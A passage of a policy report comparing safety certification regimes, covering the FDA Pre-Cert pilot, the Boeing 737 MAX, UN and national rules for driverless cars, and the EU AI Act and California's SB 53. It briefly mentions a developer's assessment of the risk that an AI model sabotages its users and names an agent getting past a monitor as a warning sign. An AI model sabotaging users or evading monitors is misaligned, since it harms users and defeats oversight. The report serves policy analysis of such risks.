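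In October 2025 Anthropic published an argument of this sort about a real product, in a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the people using it. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not zero. The outside evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. The exchange was useful because METR could point to particular steps it found weak. However, it was voluntary, and Anthropic had already released the model.

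The robot's safety case could draw on well-understood physics and a map of the town. An AI developer has no equally reliable basis for predicting real-world behaviour from test results, so writing the argument down mainly helps reviewers see where it relies on judgement.

### The FDA's attempt to approve firms

The FDA normally reviews each medical product, but software developers issue updates far more often than makers of, say, artificial hips. In 2017 the agency began a trial to test whether it could first assess a company that makes medical software, such as apps that help to diagnose a disease, and then ask less about each product. FDA's *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the agency chose nine organisations to take part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung.

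FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* explains that under the scheme the FDA was meant to appraise the company's commitment to quality, decide whether a product needed a review before sale, carry out a shortened review if so, and then follow the product's performance in real use. The appraisal covered patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether the company looked for problems before they became serious.

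The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. The main obstacle was that Congress had told the FDA to judge devices, and the agency had no legal power to ease requirements for well-run companies. McCarty (2022), in *FDA’s pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority*, reports that this lack of power also damaged the experiment, because the agency could not legally keep the results of its trial reviews from affecting applications by companies outside the pilot. According to FDAnews' *Software Precertification Pilot Highlights Need for New Approaches*, the FDA concluded that medical software needed a new "regulatory paradigm". The agency asked Congress for new powers.

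In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, who once ran the FDA's compliance work on medical devices, admits that the pilot made little impression but thinks Congress should let the agency try precertification again. The concept remains untested, because nine volunteers, several of them very large companies, could not have shown whether a good appraisal predicts safe products. To learn that, the FDA would have had to appraise weak companies too and compare how the companies' products performed.

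### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees check compliance on its behalf. It has delegated this work in some form for decades, because the manufacturers have far more engineers who understand the designs than it does. The arrangement failed badly with MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

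In its original design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but in 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not sent them an updated safety assessment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing also told regulators that the system's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, whereas the airliner's relied on one at a time.

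The official inquiries stressed different failures:

- The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react quickly and correctly if MCAS misfired. It had not tested them with the several alarms that a broken sensor would set off at once.
- A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.
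- A committee appointed by the US transport secretary was more favourable in January 2020. It considered delegation effective on the whole and credited it with contributing to a very safe aviation system.
- The House of Representatives' transport committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, in September 2020. It cited an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the Boeing staff acting for the FAA had perceived undue pressure.

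The favourable verdict on delegation is compatible with the others, because delegation can work well for familiar parts, where the regulator knows what to expect, and still fail for a new function whose importance only the manufacturer understands. Someone outside Boeing needed to question MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, but the people who might have done so had an outdated description of MCAS.

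Congress responded in December 2020 by tightening delegation. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical feature. The law also told the FAA to require safety management systems from aircraft manufacturers, and the FAA did so in 2024.

Boeing had already voluntarily adopted a safety management system when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but it had none. A month later, an expert review ordered by Congress reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. An auditor who checked only Boeing's written procedures would have passed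 them.

### Paperwork and how to test it

The main criticism of certifying a process is that a firm can produce all the documents without reducing any risk. Kroll and colleagues describe much of today's AI auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". In their account of past disasters, people often knew about the danger beforehand, but deadlines, money or a dislike of bad news kept them from acting. A duty to write down risks does not remove those pressures, and may add to them, because a candid list of hazards is useful to anyone who later sues the company.

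Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", so they say someone outside the firm must audit them. The National Academies add that regulators should consider whether they can also inspect sites. But an outside auditor is not enough. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company that was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, had endorsed BAE's work without reading the reports properly. The auditor needs time, competence and something to lose from a careless approval. It also helps if the firm cannot choose its auditor or dismiss one for asking awkward questions.

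Auditors also need the evidence behind the documents. The supplier's test results would have revealed the problem with General Motors' ignition switch, whereas a summary of the company's quality procedures would not. One practical method is to choose a few hazards at random from the firm's hazard list and trace each one to the design change, the test data and the engineer responsible. The auditor can also take a recent incident and check whether the firm had foreseen it. These checks take far more effort than confirming that a file is complete, but a firm that follows its process only on paper will find it hard to fake the evidence.

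Records can be useful even if no auditor reads them in time to prevent harm. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, favours a few targeted duties for AI developers, such as thorough documentation and clear accountability, built on existing areas of law. If an AI developer updated a model without recording what changed, investigators would face the same trouble that GM's unchanged part number caused.

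The strongest remedy is to tie the process to measured results, as the juice rule did. A safety case can include predictions that real use could prove wrong. Suppose a company claims that its driverless cars will illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once in ten million miles, but they do so three times in the first million. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more violations in that distance would be about 1 in 6,500. The regulator can then reject the claim without waiting for a child to be hurt, and has reason to doubt the process that produced it.

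Predictions like this work for events that are common enough to count. For a catastrophe, a developer would have to name warning signs that should appear first, such as an agent getting past a monitor, and report them honestly. The regulator would still have to trust that the chosen signs come before the disaster.

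## What do the new rules for driverless cars certify?

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, known as WP.29, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, present a safety case and report how its vehicles behave after release. The rules apply to cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. They do not cover systems that only assist a human driver (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

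The rules come in two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because WP.29 works under two treaties. Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. According to the notice from the United Nations (2026), treaty members have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of them do, so no authority can approve a car under it before the end of January 2027.

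### The six parts of the rules

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists six main parts. Between them they cover outcomes, design and process.

| Part | What the manufacturer must show or do | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, obeys traffic rules and copes with failures | Outcome |
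| Interaction with users | The system checks that a person who may have to take over is ready to do so | Mostly design |
| Safety management system | The company finds and controls risks throughout the system's life | Process |
| Test environment | Simulations, track tests and road tests give credible results | Process |
| Safety case | Evidence supports the claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Outcome, argued from design, process and test results |
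| Monitoring after release | The company records data and reports serious events and trends | Outcome, as a safety record |

The driving requirements come closest to certifying harm avoidance. The draft of early 2026 states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", as quoted in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's (2026) comments to NHTSA. These requirements include no figure comparable to the stopping distance in metres in the brake standard. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An authority therefore has to judge mostly from the manufacturer's argument whether a system meets the collision requirement.

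The Alliance considers the ban on causing collisions unachievable because something can block a sensor and every car needs time and distance to stop. This argument is only partly convincing, since a careful driver slows down when the view is poor, and a crash that somebody else causes would not break the rule. But deciding who caused a crash takes judgement, and the Alliance is right that US law requires safety standards to be more objective than that.

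The part on users distinguishes systems that may ask a person to take over from systems that never need to. If the person does not respond, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself. In September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group warned that readers could misread one clause as requiring the system to start handing over control whenever a user asked, even if the user was not ready. They also want each warning to combine light with sound or vibration, and to grow stronger if the person does not react. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists their proposals.

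The part on test environments certifies the tools the manufacturer uses to test the car. A simulation can produce thousands of near-collisions overnight, but the results mean little if the simulated rain does not affect the simulated cameras. The draft also covered the qualifications of staff who work on the simulation. The Alliance reasonably calls this too prescriptive, since an authority would learn more from comparing simulated braking with real braking than from reading staff CVs. The Alliance also complains that the rules do not specify how much testing is enough, which is harder to fix.

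An independent reviewer must examine the safety case, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the development team. Consumer Reports fears that a safety case without meaningful independent evaluation would become "a documentation exercise". Boeing's record of checking its own aircraft for the regulator supports this concern.

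The monitoring rules require prompt notice of the most serious events and periodic reports on trends. The draft's definition of a reportable event included injuries that need medical attention and crashes after which the car is towed. The Alliance objects that this could include an injury treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, or a slight bump that immobilises a car by damaging a sensor. Both could happen, but regulators can dismiss a trivial report, and they need to hear about an event before they can investigate it.

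The requirements in Regulation 185 do not fully match the instructions for assessing them. At the end of September, the United Kingdom listed requirements that have no assessment instructions and instructions that have no matching requirement. It asked whether countries should align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it. Until they decide, authorities could reasonably disagree about what an approval has verified.

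### The competent and careful driver

A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than an average driver, but the rules do not specify how quickly such a driver reacts or how much room they leave. Under a British proposal for the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard. One manufacturer might compare its system with a model of a good driver's reactions, while another might define good driving as a set of behaviours.

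The choice of model driver can decide whether a system meets the requirement. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead. Once the driver reacts, the car brakes at 7 m/s². A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in 24 metres, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 35 metres and hits the child. An automated system that needs 32 metres also hits the child, but at a lower speed than the second driver, so it performs better than the second driver and worse than the first.

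Consumer Reports and the Alliance object that nobody can measure the standard as written. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to clarify how to measure it before relying on it. The Alliance would rather wait for more research and meanwhile require only that the system pose no unreasonable risk. But "unreasonable" is no easier to measure, so its proposal would remove the comparison with a good driver without making the rule more objective.

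The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the formula for safety records, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit. A thousand cars driving 20 hours a day would take about four years to accumulate those hours. The limit can guide a safety case and later monitoring, but no company could demonstrate it on the road before approval.

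### How the balance shifted from tests to audits

The idea of combining several kinds of evidence goes back at least to 2018, when OICA, the international association of car makers, proposed three "pillars": audits, track tests and drives on real roads. A French working paper developed it further. *Automated driving safety validation* (2020), by the Direction générale des infrastructures, des transports et de la mer and another government directorate, proposed that authorities do two things:

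- **Audit the process.** They would examine how the company described its system, chose its driving scenarios and validated the result.
- **Test the performance.** On a closed site, they would stage manoeuvres too dangerous for public roads and check whether the company's simulations had predicted the results. On open roads, they would see how the system handled ordinary traffic and whether it stayed within its operational design domain.

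The paper also suggested mixing standard tests with ones chosen for the particular system, and considering random tests. It described auditing the process as useful but recommended that performance be "predominant".

The EU's 2022 rule already required a safety management system, relevant traffic scenarios, checks on simulations, and data from vehicles in use. The UN rules combine the same elements but, as Japan's co-chair said, put less weight on tests. An authority may run its own tests to confirm a safety case, but Global Technical Regulation 26 leaves this to each country.

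This change is understandable because a fixed set of tests can cover so little. But the manufacturer supplies nearly everything else in the package, including the safety case, the simulation results and the reports after release. The main exception is the tests that the authority runs itself. The French proposal for random tests would have kept some of the testing independent of manufacturers without telling them what to prepare for.

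### One text for two systems of certification

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States. Members of the 1998 treaty should start bringing a new regulation into national law, but a country that decides it cannot do so need only give the others its reasons in writing.

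The technical requirements are the same in both versions, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explanation by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The versions differ in who checks that the requirements are met. Under Regulation 185, an authority audits the management system and assesses the safety case before the car goes on sale. A country that uses self-certification could accept the manufacturer's declaration that it has met the same requirements, and examine the evidence later.

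This division works well for a crash test, which any competent laboratory can repeat. A safety case gives much less assurance if nobody outside the company has tried to find flaws in it.

Type approval also has a weakness, because countries can accept a car on the judgement of the authority that approved it elsewhere. When Switzerland asked whether every national authority had to meet the competence requirements in Regulation 185, the United Kingdom answered that they applied only to the authority granting an approval. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the rules. If that is right, a car could be sold in many countries after a superficial review in one. The Alliance uses the lack of capacity to argue against review before sale, but it is an equally good reason to train assessors.

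WP.29's members have begun work on this. A series of workshops on applying the rules started on 15 October, and a guidance document should be ready for adoption in March 2027. China is basing a national regulation on the UN text and adding more detailed requirements.

### After a software update

An approval applies to the system an authority assessed, but manufacturers keep changing their software. An older UN rule, Regulation 156, requires them to check before each update whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update. Otherwise, it can release the update and keep a record.

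Many software updates fall between those that clearly need no approval, such as a new font on the passengers' screen, and those that clearly do, such as letting the car drive in snow. For example, retraining the system to give cyclists more room should make the car safer, but it might also bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. The company therefore has to identify every claim in its safety case that the change could affect and test those claims again.

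Nobody has settled how large a change must be before it needs approval. System updates and their thresholds are on the agenda for a second phase of UN work. Its first meeting is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and draft amendments are due by January 2029. The Alliance wants to avoid full recertification for small extensions of the conditions in which a car may drive.

In October, the Netherlands suggested a more radical approach, in which a manufacturer would run an "AI management system" covering its data, training, tests and changes, and would not need new approval for each version of a model. This would suit companies that update often, but it would rely even more on process, because an audit can confirm that a company tests every update but not that the latest one drives well.

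Japan raised a related problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. It pointed out that their decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, so investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Updates to such systems are also harder to assess, because retraining the model could change any part of the car's behaviour. If a separate component recognises cyclists, engineers can retrain it and concentrate their tests there.

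### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UN rules do not specify who is legally responsible when an automated system drives badly. Britain answered that question in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must authorise a car before it may legally drive itself, and may do so only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must also set out safety principles for these decisions. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall.

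Responsibility depends on who is in the car:

- An **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. It must have the money and competence to keep the vehicle up to the standard, including after updates.
- A **user-in-charge** is someone in the car who can take over. While the system is driving, this person is not guilty of offences such as speeding, but must respond if the system asks them to take control. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance.
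- A **licensed operator** oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, as in a driverless taxi.

An injured person can claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government can fine the authorised entity, order it to correct a problem or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

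The British system therefore certifies both a vehicle and an organisation, and treats the organisation somewhat like a driver who can lose a licence. This gives the organisation a strong reason to correct faults after approval. This becomes more complicated when one firm supplies driving software to several car makers. British officials told the UN group in October that approving such software separately would avoid repeated assessments, but that companies might withhold information from one another and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

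Most of this system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, wrote in July that the government still had to develop detailed regulations, guidance and procedures for authorising vehicles, monitoring them in use and licensing operators. Gardner expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical content.

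### The United States votes for the rules

The United States voted for the UN rules on 24 June. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed voluntary review programme, the next day, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. In its official summary, NHTSA cited its own reevaluation, the public comments and progress on other initiatives as its reasons. AV STEP would have required an independent assessor, but none of the initiatives NHTSA has described since would require one.

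The most important of the new rules is the planned one on how automated systems drive. According to *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency announced on 10 March that it had begun work on the rule, and it expects to produce one or more federal safety standards. In January 2025, in a passage that the Alliance quotes, NHTSA had written that "the data, methods, and metrics" for such standards did not yet exist. At the end of July 2026 it was still describing the start of a process and reported no proposed tests.

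The tests are meant to cover "behavioral competencies", such as giving way to an ambulance. The Alliance objects that there is no agreed way to measure these. An objective test of a single competency is possible. For example, an ambulance could approach from behind with its siren on, and the car would have to clear the lane within a set time. But a car that passed this test on a wide, empty road might still block an ambulance at a crowded junction.

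NHTSA's July warning about emergency services shows how it acts without such a standard. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency called the cars' behaviour around emergency crews a "functional insufficiency" and told developers to bring solutions to meetings it planned to schedule by the end of the month. It threatened enforcement but named no company and set no measurable requirement. Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a bill on coordination between driverless cars and emergency services. The UN draft requires cars to react appropriately to emergency vehicles, but it doesn't give a figure either.

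Much of what the UN made compulsory may become advice in the United States. NHTSA told the UN group in October that it was updating its voluntary guidance and might include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and emergency crews. It plans to accept comments until the end of July 2027. The Alliance argues that a requirement to write a safety case could not be a federal safety standard, because those standards must concern vehicle performance. It suggests a separate regulation on documents and audits. This seems workable, and Congress could remove any doubt about NHTSA's authority by granting it explicitly.

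### Zoox and the SELF DRIVE Act

NHTSA's only control over cars without a steering wheel or pedals before release is to attach conditions to the exemption they need while the old equipment rules remain. Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, tried to avoid needing an exemption in 2022 by certifying that its car met all the standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification. In August 2025 it ended the inquiry and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company stop stating that the cars complied.

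Sidley explains that demonstration exemptions do not permit "sale or lease", and a full commercial service needs a separate commercial exemption. NHTSA used to attach fixed conditions to commercial exemptions for the life of the vehicles. It now plans to issue an "operational authorization" for what the system can already do, for example driving slowly in one district, and to widen or tighten it later. This resembles the staged approval that London and Danks proposed in 2018. In its July summary, NHTSA reported that it was reviewing commercial applications in this way, but it did not report granting an exemption to Zoox or any other driverless car company.

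The exemptions have two large gaps. By law, a company may normally sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. NHTSA's control also depends more on a car's equipment than on how well it drives. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo's do, can meet the existing standards without an exemption, so the agency has no opportunity to set conditions.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require developers to prepare a safety case. It would also restrict states' power to set their own performance rules for these cars. In June, Covington still listed the federal framework bills as proposals. Requiring a safety case would improve on the present federal rules, but Consumer Reports' concern applies here too, because the document would be of limited use unless someone outside the company had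 to assess it. Consumer Reports also wants states and cities to keep their authority over driverless cars, because they deal with matters such as school zones and emergency crews.

### Evidence so far

No car has yet gone through the UN's combination of requirements, so nobody knows whether it makes driverless cars safer. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, has combined audits, tests and reporting since 2021, but only a few models have used it. Waymo has a good safety record in the United States, which requires neither a safety case nor a safety management system. That record shows that a capable company can do well without the rules, but not how a less careful one would behave.

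Informed opinion on the UN rules is mostly favourable. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer who leads research on safe autonomy there, welcomed the common requirements and tests. The Alliance supported adoption despite its many objections. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, was more cautious. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director called the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

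There is some evidence that monitoring leads to repairs. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Under a version that took effect in June 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance by the end of that year. By July 2026 its follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But the data collected under the order don't include the number of miles driven, which Consumer Reports, like Teoh and colleagues, wants companies to disclose.

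Regulators also want to spot dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. In October, the European Commission presented research to the UN group that tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of American drivers. The best sign was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, this measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. That is promising, but the drivers were human, and an automated system might keep a safe distance and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

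Monitoring also depends on honest reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. NHTSA could not have done the same because it had not issued any.

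The UN draft addressed this danger by requiring a car to stay still after a collision unless an emergency worker directs it to move. The Alliance points out that help may be slow to arrive in parts of the United States, and a stationary car on a fast road could cause a second crash. Even so, a car that cannot tell whether someone is underneath it should not move.

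## What do AI laws require developers to show?

The European Union regulates driverless cars mainly through vehicle type approval, so its AI Act hardly applies to them. The Act covers many other uses of AI, from software that ranks job applicants to the models behind chatbots. Like the main AI laws elsewhere, it mostly requires developers to show how they manage risk. Of the rules in this table, only the Chinese ones come with a numerical pass mark for the system itself.

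| Rules | What the developer must show | What this concerns | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Risk management, suitable data, logging, human oversight, adequate accuracy | Process and design, plus test results judged by the developer's own limits | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside body |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Evaluations, control of severe risks, security, incident reports | Process and test results | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases if it has signed the code of practice |
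| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A published safety framework that the developer follows, and reports on models and incidents | Process | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Process | The developer |
| China's rules for public chatbots (since August 2023) | Acceptable answers and correct refusals in sample tests | Test results and process | The developer or an assessor it hires, then the state |

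### Two routes for high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use or because it is a safety component of a product that has its own EU safety law. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must show in one of two ways that it meets the Act's requirements.

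Under **internal control**, the provider does all the checking. The legal text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act. The provider must also examine its technical documentation to assess whether the product meets the requirements, and confirm that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

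The other route involves a **notified body**, an organisation, often private, that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the procedure:

1. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system.
2. It studies the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs this.
3. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run suitable tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it.
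4. If all other reasonable means have failed to settle the question, it can examine the trained model.
5. It grants or refuses a certificate. Afterwards it audits the provider periodically and reviews any change that could affect compliance.

Few of the listed uses require this second route, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and internal control is the only procedure in seven of them, including education, employment, credit and policing. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can choose internal control only if it has applied official standards that cover the requirements. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority replaces the private assessor. Products with their own safety law follow that law's procedure, with the AI requirements added.

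Internal control resembles the way American carmakers certify their own cars. An American regulator can buy a car and measure it against a published limit. European authorities can also examine an AI system after its release, but for most requirements they have no figure to compare it with.

### Standards without pass marks

The missing figures could have come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU officially recognises. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission requested standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August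 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. It gives companies a clearer way to meet one article of the Act, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". In a public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has chapters on staff competence, testing, data, suppliers, updates and incidents. It applies to a broad range of AI systems, so it could not sensibly prescribe how accurate any one of them must be.

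The planned standard on risk management, EN 18228, is still a draft. As StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises it, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. The provider must also set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable. According to DIN, the German standards institute, the draft itself "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to set this limit. Because no single level would suit both exam scoring and border control, there is reason to set several, but the draft leaves all of them to the companies being regulated.

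*AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises two German studies of how firms and experts approach certification. Firms in the car, finance and food industries often asked for clearly defined performance thresholds. In 15 interviews, experts said that methods for explaining a model's decisions can reveal errors such as bias but cannot establish that a model is safe to use. Fresz and colleagues conclude that certification will rely mainly on analysing how developers build their systems.

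If the high-risk rules applied today, a company selling a biometric system such as face recognition would need a notified body to check it, because no official standards yet cover the requirements for the product. Once those standards exist, the company could follow them and do the check itself.

### The postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as reasons.

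A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without certification until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early, but many will lose it soon because AI products change so often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't significantly changed.

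Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the requirements are still too demanding. The core requirements have indeed changed little, but one smaller change could matter for safety records. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring products after release and will publish a voluntary one instead. This gives providers more flexibility but may make it harder for authorities to compare their results.

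### A CV-sorting program on the European route

Suppose a company trains a program on ten years of hiring decisions and sells it to rank applicants for supermarket jobs. Recruitment is one of the listed uses, so the company would follow the internal control procedure.

| Step | What the company does | What this examines | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Lists hazards, such as ranking people lower because they took time off to raise children | Process | The company |
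| Data | Checks whether the old hiring decisions were biased | Process | The company |
| Safeguards | Adds logs and lets a recruiter overrule the ranking | Design | The company |
| Testing | Measures accuracy and compares how the program treats different groups | Outcome, as a test result | The company |
| Quality management | Sets procedures for suppliers, updates and complaints | Process | The company |
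| Declaration | Compares its documents with the Act, signs the declaration and registers the program in an EU database | Documents about all three | The company |
| After the sale | Monitors the program and reports serious incidents | Outcome, as a record of use | The company, and a national authority if it investigates |

No outsider has to examine the program before employers start using it, and the company decides what counts as passing its own tests. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the program shortlists 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The program passes if the company allows a gap of up to ten percentage points, because the gap is five points, but it fails if the company requires the women's rate to be at least four fifths of the men's, because the women's rate is only three quarters of the men's. The Act sets neither limit. A rejected applicant could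 still sue under discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect that the program had discriminated against her.

To check for such bias, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health. The Omnibus lets it use such sensitive data under strict conditions, for instance that other data would not be enough and that the company deletes it afterwards. This removes one obstacle that Coglianese and Crum identified, a ban on using sensitive data that stops developers from checking for discrimination.

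### General-purpose models and the code of practice

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, so it has no single use to assess, and the AI Act has separate rules for it. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

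A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Its safety chapter covers four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A developer that signs must define in advance which levels of risk it would accept, and may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

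The code therefore requires developers to achieve a result, but each developer defines that result. This is still better than only requiring them to write a plan, because the AI Office can compare a developer's limits with its competitors' and question unusually lax ones.

Signing a code gives developers limited legal protection. The Omnibus confirms that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Only a harmonised standard could do that, and the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing.

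The Act comes closest to regulating an outcome in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not sell AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An authority can test for this without reading a management plan, by trying to produce the images with fictional prompts and consenting subjects. But one image that gets past the filters does not prove a violation if the safeguards were adequate. As with NHTSA's power over defects, nobody has to certify compliance beforehand.

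### California and New York

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for developers to publish more about their models and supported outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. SB 53, which California's governor signed that September, includes disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but it does not require outside evaluation.

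The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When these companies release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also summarize the risks from models they use internally and send these summaries to the state.

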